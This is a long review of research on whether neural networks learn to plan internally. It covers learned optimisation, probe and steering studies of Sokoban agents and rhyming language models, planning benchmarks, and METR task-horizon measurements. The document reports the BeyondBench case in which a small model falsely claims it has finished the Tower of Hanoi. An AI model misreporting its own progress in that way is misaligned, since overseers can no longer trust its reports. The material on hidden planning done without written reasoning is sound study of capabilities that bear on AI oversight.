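They illustrate the effect of varied tasks with a simple model. Optimisation comes in bits, each of which halves the number of policies still in the running. Training supplies *P* bits in total. Building a network that can contribute *x* bits of its own on each task uses up *f*(*x*) of them. Training has to divide the remainder among *N* kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network, by contrast, can apply all *x* bits to whichever task it faces. The optimisation that each task receives is therefore:

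(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*². The table shows the value of *x* that gives each task the most optimisation.

| Kinds of task | Best value of x | Bits per task with search | Bits per task without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The network's own search supplies about 2 per cent of the optimisation with 20 kinds of task, 40 per cent with 100, and all of it with 200.

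Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The least realistic assumption is probably that every task needs a completely different policy, since rules that work for many tasks make the effective *N* much smaller. Still, the model explains why a network that keeps meeting new situations might benefit from learning to search. It is also consistent with their view of most networks in 2019. Developers used vastly more computation to train those networks than to run them, so it generally made sense for training to do most of the optimising and produce well-tuned rules of thumb.

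Their second argument applies even when the training task never varies. Suppose a network trains on a single long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would take a lot of space, but a procedure for solving any maze is fairly short. If training strongly favours compact solutions, it might produce a network that can solve all mazes even though it has only seen one.

Several features of the network and its training also matter:

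- Local changes to the parameters must be able to lead to a search algorithm. A network could have room for an excellent planner that training never finds.
- The network must have enough computation for each decision. In the toy model, this puts a ceiling on *x*.
- Memory helps. According to *Notes on Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2023), storing intermediate results makes learned search more likely. A search usually has to keep track of what it has already tried.
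- A search program that developers have already built in makes learned search less useful.

Hubinger and colleagues add that tasks involving people may make learned search more likely. People plan, so a network that predicts what they will do may need some machinery for planning, and it could then reuse that machinery to choose its own actions. This supports Carlsmith's suggestion about text prediction. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many narrow systems instead of one general one to make learned search less likely.

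### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues gave a network memory and let it repeat its computation several times before each move. These conditions favoured learning to plan, but the researchers gave the network no planning algorithm. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error, without a built-in model of its environment. They wrote that they trusted this method to produce the ability to plan.

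One of the tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. The network played well, and it solved more puzzles when the researchers gave it extra time to compute. One would expect this of a planner, but a set of complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

To find out which it was, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside a network of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The network had three layers, ran each one three times per move, and had trained on 250 million moves. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their definition doesn't require a separate world model, since a network could make the predictions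 in some other way.

Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network would track two facts about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, if it ever would, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. These facts depend on what the network will do, so nobody can read them directly off the board.

The researchers looked for them with linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple program that learns to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Each probe received only the 32 activations that corresponded to a single square and had 160 parameters, far too few to solve the puzzle itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. These probes predicted both facts far better than probes given the board instead of the activations.

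When the researchers decoded every square and drew the results as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. By repeating this as the network ran, they could watch the routes develop. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network often extended several at once. In one puzzle it seemed to start with a short route, detect that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one. In another it reassigned a box to a different target.

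This resembles bidirectional search, in which a planner searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. Suppose a courier's depot is ten junctions from a hospital and each junction leads to three new ones. Searching from the depot alone means following up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. If she also searches backward from the hospital, she follows only about 3⁵ = 243 from each end, or 486 in all. Bush and colleagues note that common planning algorithms in reinforcement learning don't work this way, so the network had not simply learned the algorithm its designers would have built.

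The researchers also made the network stand still for its first five moves, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation. Over 1,000 games, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately as these rounds went on. This result alone shows only that the network was settling on what it would do. But the extra time also let it solve more puzzles, so the moves it settled on were probably better than the ones it would have made without that time.

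### Changing the network's plans

A probe can decode information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the network acted on the decoded plans by altering them. They built 400 puzzles, each with a short and a long route to the solution. In 200 the agent had to choose a path, and in the other 200 it had to push a box along one. They then changed the network's activations so that it would represent squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as the way to go. They counted the change as a success if the network solved the puzzle by the longer route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size using probes with random parameters.

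| Layer changed | Agent took the long path | With random probes | Box took the long path | With random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between random probes, so the result for boxes in the first layer is weak. The third-layer results are much harder to explain unless the network was using the plans. When Bush and colleagues decoded the network's activations after a change, they found examples in which it had formed a whole new plan along the longer route.

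They also looked at when planning appeared, using copies of the network saved after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans were easiest to decode also gained the most from extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues followed a similar network for longer in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and found that the gain from extra time emerged within the first 70 million steps. After that, it kept growing on hard puzzles but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network had learned to solve more of the medium puzzles without the extra time.

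A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), describes the mechanism in more detail. The network stores its future moves in particular parts of its memory, and some of its connections extend a stored path from one square to the next. To extend it correctly, these connections have to reflect how a move changes positions on the board. They amount to a small piece of a world model that nobody built into the network.

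Together these studies are the clearest evidence that training can produce planning that nobody designed. But learning to plan was easier in Sokoban because moves affect only nearby squares and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They found it too in a ResNet, a type of network that doesn't carry information over between moves, so that kind of memory may help without being essential. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

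In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero looks ahead internally, without its search program. This suggests that the strength of a chess network without a search program may not come from stored responses alone. Bush and colleagues point out that the study didn't investigate whether the network had a wider capacity to plan.

### How a language model chooses a rhyme

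Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first train them to predict the next token in existing text, and predicting it well can require anticipating what comes after it. One of Anthropic's researchers gave a simple example in a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To get "An" right, it has to anticipate, at least roughly, that the next word will begin with a vowel.

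In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." To check whether the model had planned the rhyme or chosen it only near the end of the line, they broke its activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept or sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

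They then intervened on those features. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit", and suppressing the feature for the rhyming sound made it end with "jaguar". Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme, dropping "like a" to give "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

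This is good evidence that Haiku selected a word in advance and wrote towards it, but not that it always does so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. The experiment also shows less than the Sokoban evidence does. Two candidate words were active at once, but it doesn't show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one.

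In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for the same thing in a smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and did not find it. Given the line about the carrot, the model, which has about 2 billion parameters, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes well enough. To count as planning, a feature had to point towards a later word, and suppressing the feature early had to remove that word and also change the next token and at least one token in between. No feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" began to matter only when the model was about to write it.

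The same model did seem to plan when it wrote computer code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which its solution referred to with the number 1. Nainani and colleagues found a feature for this "1" well before the model wrote it, when it was about to write a comma to make room for further instructions. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. Across such tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

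### Whether planning grows with model size

If planning is a by-product of sophistication, larger models should do more of it. Researchers disagree about how to measure this. In 2024 Wu and colleagues looked for computation that helps only with tokens after the next one, and found more of it in larger models. In 2025 Dong and colleagues asked models to write stories and used probes on the models' representations of the prompt to predict features of the stories. Dong's team took successful prediction as a sign of planning.

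Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable but doesn't need to plan. They require a model to have an internal representation of a later word that both causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the preceding words so that they lead up to it (backward planning).

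They tested this on Qwen-3, a family of openly available models, with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Accuracy rose with size, and the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. Knowing the answer was not enough, since on a similar task smaller models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

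In the models that succeeded, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the article "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, making the features five times as strong helped a great deal, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Those models seem to have had the beginnings of the mechanism but used it unreliably.

Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, against roughly 60 per cent for normal rhyming, so they were planning forward. The intervention also changed the words in between, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach than the old ones had. Hanna and Ameisen did find occasional signs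 of planning over short phrases, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines that end in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. This changed the rhyme in every model, although less reliably in those that were bad at rhyming. It could also change the rest of the line. Given a first line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "pain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain".

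To test whether models wrote the second line to lead up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the models to fill in that word. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, even though the prompt no longer indicated that the word should rhyme.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test, whether a line written for a new rhyme leads to that rhyme better than the original line does. Small models could pass the easier test with very little preparation for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also found that planning was weaker in small models.

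Another problem is that a change at the last word of the first line may only change the cue. If someone changed "hospital" to "bakery" in the courier's note, she would go to the bakery whether she planned her route in advance or chose each turn as she reached it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore compared the last word with the line break after it, replacing a model's activations at each point with those from a couplet with a different rhyme.

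They did this in models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used this information. A replacement at the line break produced the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where only changes at the last word worked. The Gemma estimate rests on five pairs of prompts, with an error range of 48 to 78 per cent. Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern, with strong effects at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

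A model could still plan without using the line break, by keeping a plan at the last word or forming one partway through the line. But Ma and Rui show that size alone doesn't determine how a model handles a rhyme, because a model with 70 billion parameters did not do what one with 27 billion did. They also show that probes are not enough, because anyone who relied on them alone would have concluded that all three of the largest models stored a plan at the line break and used it.

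Hanna and Ameisen suggest two reasons why planning might appear only in larger models, and then only on some tasks. Planning is hard to learn, so a model may learn it only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve its predictions. When a model trains on existing text, its mistakes also don't change the text it continues from. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the "an" in the text. A model that trains on its own outputs has to continue from the wrong article, so they expect reinforcement learning of that kind to put more pressure on models to plan.

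The existing evidence is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. Maar and colleagues found that models scored higher on measures of planning after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Nainani and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved planning that was already present. But instruction tuning can combine several methods, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a model learning from its own outputs.

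### Planning or many narrow heuristics

A network that seems to plan might instead contain thousands of narrow heuristics, or rules of thumb, and no general ability to plan. In Sokoban, the rule "never push a box into an empty corner" avoids a failure many moves away without predicting anything. Some readers of Wentworth's post thought language models worked largely this way, with many specialised pieces and nothing that deserved to be called general search.

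The two explanations overlap, because a good search uses heuristics to decide what to examine, and a large enough set of heuristics might combine into something like a search. The post *Searching for Search* argues that researchers have little idea which algorithms neural networks learn, and that the possible search algorithms are more varied than the usual examples suggest. If so, a study that looks only for familiar algorithms could miss a planner.

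Research on language models gives the heuristics explanation some support. Maar and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma2 9B that produce a rhyme contribute little when the model answers a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe planning in Qwen-3 as piecemeal. A model learns to anticipate the word "accountant", and may separately learn to anticipate a rhyme, depending on how common and useful each skill is in training. This is very different from Wentworth's single procedure that can take on any problem, though the model could still be planning, using many small planners that each handle one task.

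Even the small planners may be relying on simple word associations. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards "rain", and the model writes "sun and" just before it. The model may have worked backwards from the rhyme, or "sun" may have become more likely simply because it is associated with "rain". In the second case, the model needn't have represented where the line was going. Hanna and Ameisen checked for this in the accountant task by strengthening the features for "accountant" while holding the model's other features fixed, so that they could affect the article only directly. Most of the benefit of strengthening them disappeared. The features for the planned word therefore seem to work through an intermediate step that selects the article, which is more like working backwards than simple association.

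To distinguish planning from heuristics, an experiment should change the network's representation of a future action and find that the steps leading up to it change to match. Decoding the future action is not enough. The experiment should also show that the network compares alternatives by their results. One way is to make the preferred route fail far from the start, for example by removing a bridge, and see whether the network changes its first move as a result. If it does this for several goals, and in combinations of circumstances that were absent from training, a list of narrow rules becomes a much less plausible explanation.

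The Sokoban network meets most of this standard. Its planned routes determine its moves. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it revised its plan when walls appeared or disappeared, and others in which it planned with more boxes and targets than it had trained on. These examples are not a systematic test, and because the goal was always to put boxes on targets, they provide little evidence about whether the network could plan for other goals.

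None of the rhyme experiments tests how a model compares its options. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed "rabbit", they removed an option rather than making it worse. A stronger test would leave the features for "rabbit" alone but make the word a bad choice, for instance by asking for a couplet that mentions no animals. If those features still appeared at the line break and the model then switched to "habit" because "rabbit" would break the rule, it would be choosing between endings by their consequences.

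## What tests show about planning in current language models

Researchers have studied the internal workings of only a few models, mostly on small tasks such as finding a rhyme. Most of the evidence about planning in the largest language models comes from setting them problems and scoring their answers. Scores on nearly all these tests have risen steeply as models have become more capable. But a high score is good evidence of planning only if the model could not easily have reached it another way, for instance by following a familiar procedure or correcting its mistakes as it went.

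### Stacking blocks

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam (2022) objected that most claims about planning in language models rested on common-sense tasks, where a model might just be retrieving an answer from its vast knowledge. He, Subbarao Kambhampati and others built a set of tests from the kinds of problem used in automated planning. Researchers in that field write programs, called classical planners, that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal.

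The best-known task is Blocksworld. The model has to rearrange lettered blocks by picking them up, putting them down, stacking them and unstacking them. It can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. Suppose C sits on A, B is on the table beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The right first step is to move C to the table, even though this achieves no part of the goal by itself. Putting B on C first would achieve part of the goal, but it would bury A under two blocks.

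PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones. Later tests used random strings of letters instead. The underlying problem stays the same, so a classical planner does as well as before, but a model that relied on having read about blocks should do worse.

The language models of 2022 did badly even on the ordinary version, and some early models could not solve a single renamed task. The first large improvement came in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an early version of o1 solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary block-stacking tasks but only 52.8 per cent of the Mystery ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a later study of o1, described the change as a move from approximate retrieval to approximate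 reasoning.

### Newer models and harder tasks

PlanBench's block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, which makes them too easy to separate the best current models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, therefore generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some had up to 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use outside tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

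| System | Tasks solved, ordinary words | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did so much better than GPT-4.1 because OpenAI had trained it specifically for reasoning problems. Using random names also makes less difference than it used to. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41 per cent fewer tasks when the names were random, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6 per cent fewer.

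Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a renamed domain from its structure, for example identifying a disguised puzzle as Sokoban. It did this consistently in four domains and never in the other four. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary words, so recognition can't account for most of its success.

Gemini also had weaknesses that the totals don't show. It solved 16 of 45 tasks in a domain about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini needed far more computation than the classical planners, which can solve some of these tasks in seconds on a single processor.

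### When a recipe is enough

Any Blocksworld problem can be solved by moving every block onto the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini use this method often. A model that follows it has to track where each block is, so it needs some kind of world model, but it doesn't have to compare courses of action. A valid plan for 400 blocks may therefore involve very little search.

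Asking for the shortest plan makes the test harder. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In their main tasks, the model has to collect particular blocks from different towers and build a new tower from them. The bottom block of the new tower can stay where it is once the model has cleared the blocks above it. The smallest number of steps is then:

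C = (2 × number of blocks lying on top of the wanted ones) + 2 × (number of wanted blocks − 1)

If the new tower needs three blocks that have two, three and no blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 14 steps, 10 to remove the blocks on top and 4 to build the tower.

Gemini found the shortest possible plans for some tasks with more than 100 wanted blocks. It also did this when the researchers rewrote the problem as an abstract graph with no mention of towers, although it began to fail sooner. LAMA, a classical planner that looks for any valid plan, had difficulty at about 25 wanted blocks. A second planner, which guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the tasks, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

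In these tasks, however, a simple recipe also gives the shortest plan. The model can find the next wanted block, clear it, move it, and repeat. Bohnet and colleagues then put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that dealing with one could affect the other. Gemini still produced valid plans about 58 per cent of the time, as it had before, but the share of tasks it solved in the fewest steps fell from 21 per cent to 10 per cent. Its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent too long. (The figure of 21 per cent for the easier tasks is hard to square with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans stay exactly at the minimum.)

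Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the best strategy for the simple case and used a worse one when that strategy no longer applied. Its written reasoning also suggested to them that it simulated the moves one at a time. This is fairly good evidence of prediction, but weaker evidence of a general ability to search.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, argued that reasoning models have a more basic limit. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using puzzles of adjustable size. On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well or better and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones.

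One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. Models began to fail badly at around eight disks. They also wrote less when a puzzle was too hard for them, although they had room to write more.

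*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three objections:

- The tests counted a model as failing when it could not fit the full list of moves into its answer.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution.
- The length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

The objection about impossible puzzles is right. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, and the tests included larger groups.

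Output limits explain less of the failure. If writing down one move takes ten tokens, a solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, which is more than most models could produce. But failures began at eight disks, where a solution has 255 moves and takes only 2,550 tokens. A model should have had room for that even if it went through the moves several times while reasoning.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests and found support for each side in one of them. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible crossings. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at about eight disks, even when the researchers let them solve it a few moves at a time.

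The third objection matters most for judging whether models plan. A short textbook procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, so a model that knows it doesn't need to search. A model that fails at eight disks may therefore be unable to carry out a long series of moves without a mistake. Its failure is weak evidence about whether it could find a plan for a problem that has no such procedure.

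### Planning and carrying out a plan

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a slip. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had to move seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. It followed the rules for 22 moves, then broke them by putting disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. After about 40 more moves, many of them impossible, its output stated at move 63 that all the disks had arrived.

Slips like this are enough to cause a collapse. Suppose a model knows the right method, has the same chance of getting each move right, and cannot recover from a mistake. The table shows how often it would complete the whole puzzle.

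| Chance of getting each move right | 7 disks (127 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The model in the top row would seem to reach the limit of its planning ability between seven and ten disks, although its knowledge of the method stays the same. The model in the bottom row differs only in carrying out each step more reliably, yet it would seem far better at planning.

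In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan and all the information needed to follow it. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, even when the smaller ones were perfect at a single step. Models were also more likely to make a mistake if the text so far contained their earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not eliminate this effect, but having them reason in writing before each answer reduced it.

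A rise in scores on long puzzles may reflect better execution, better planning or both. A model could be good at choosing plans and still fail most long tasks by making mistakes in carrying them out. Scores on tasks with hundreds of steps therefore probably understate how well early models could plan, and part of the later improvement comes from more careful execution.

### What writing out the reasoning adds

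A model with a fixed series of layers can search further by writing out its steps. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can store intermediate results in the text and apply the same parameters to them repeatedly. In the puzzle with three blocks, it can write that putting B on C would bury A, reject that move, and try moving C first. Returning to an earlier point like this after a failure is called backtracking.

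Developers can strengthen both this habit and internal planning by rewarding a model for right answers to problems that a program can check. They can also teach the habit directly. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a training method intended to help models correct their course, and tests it on Blocksworld, where a bad move can make a later step impossible.

Models write more when a problem is unfamiliar. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. This fits the idea that planning is most useful where stored responses fail. The result on small puzzles from Shojaee and colleagues also fits, because a model that already knows the answer gains nothing from deliberating.

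Words such as "wait, that won't work" are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three small models twice on each problem and identified the first attempts in which a model changed direction. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B got 26 per cent of maths problems right on the second attempt when it had changed direction on the first, and 67 per cent when it had not. This shows that an observer can't count changes of direction as successful planning, but it doesn't show that backtracking does harm, because the models may have changed direction mainly on problems that were too hard for them.

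A model may also plan without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks without letting it write out its reasoning. According to the post, the result is in line with an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that Astra can solve maths problems that take people about 30 minutes without written reasoning. The researchers had earlier expected models to reach that level only at the end of the decade. Many of these problems may need calculation or recall rather than planning. But Astra did especially well on tasks that require several successive steps, and a model that can take those steps internally could do some of its planning without showing it in its text.

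### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, makes recipes less useful by giving the model worlds it has never seen. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

When the ARC-AGI-3 test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, The Decoder reported. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results come from a standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game. This harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes the model writes. With a different harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent. Since the same model scored much higher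 with this harness, much of its shortfall in the standard test was probably due to a lack of memory rather than an inability to plan.

Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and what it intended to do. One note set out a plan to extend one mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. The notes alone don't prove that Astra planned, but the number of actions it took is further evidence. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. A player that relied on trial and error would use extra actions making mistakes, so Astra seems to have worked out many of the consequences of its actions before taking them.

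ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols' movements, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Together, these amounted to a world model and a search procedure outside Astra itself. This looks like a small case of the self-improvement route, but Astra may have written the programs only because training on code had taught it to write solvers for mazes.

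These games are still much simpler than most real-world situations. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite end. ARC Prize itself says that the test doesn't represent the complexity of real life.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires the model to succeed more reliably.

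METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5. METR later cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The paper also estimated that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in METR's original series from 2019 to 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

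In November, METR researchers published a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish still doubles every 3.6 months.

METR has always published these numbers with warnings. As of January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that this kind of uncertainty changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute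 tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Time horizons are also much shorter for everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from inside two companies to estimate 80 per cent horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The trend on METR's tasks would predict a horizon about 33 times as long at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, while an expert who knows the project may be several times faster. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

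Completion rates for research tasks are lower, but they are rising too. According to company figures given in the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

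These figures suggest that the agents often fail for reasons other than the length of the task. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, agents that succeeded on 80 per cent of 16-minute tasks would succeed on only about 8 per cent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI reports 46 per cent. The kind of task makes a large difference. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run them.

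METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Still, the best recent models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Judging which test will be worth running requires predicting distant results, and no program can check the answer right away.

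### Why a long task need not take a long plan

A woman can drive for six hours to an unfamiliar airport without ever planning much beyond the next junction. At each junction she follows the sign with a picture of an aeroplane, and if she takes a wrong turn, she uses the next sign to get back on course.

Agents that write software often work in similar conditions. They can make a change, run a test, read the error message and try again. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. Without any correction, it would finish the task about 0.6 per cent of the time. If it could detect each failure and had three tries at every step, it would finish almost 99 per cent of the time, without looking any further ahead.

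A system can also do much of a task by following familiar routines. Much programming follows a standard order, such as reading the existing code, writing a function, testing it and recording the change. A model that has seen this order millions of times can reproduce it as a stored response, with a little planning inside each stage.

The software around the model may also do some of the planning. Developers can write a harness that breaks a job into parts, keeps a list of what remains, and prompts the model to move on. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness people built for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Most of the strategy in the first case presumably came from the people who wrote the harness.

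Tasks in which an early choice has late consequences that the agent can't undo would give better evidence of long-range planning. Sokoban is one example, because its pushes can be irreversible. Corrêa and colleagues required a complete plan before the first move, so the models got no feedback from the puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of their 45 Sokoban tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 solved none, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Current models can therefore look ahead to some extent without outside correction, but less reliably than their scores on long software tasks might suggest.

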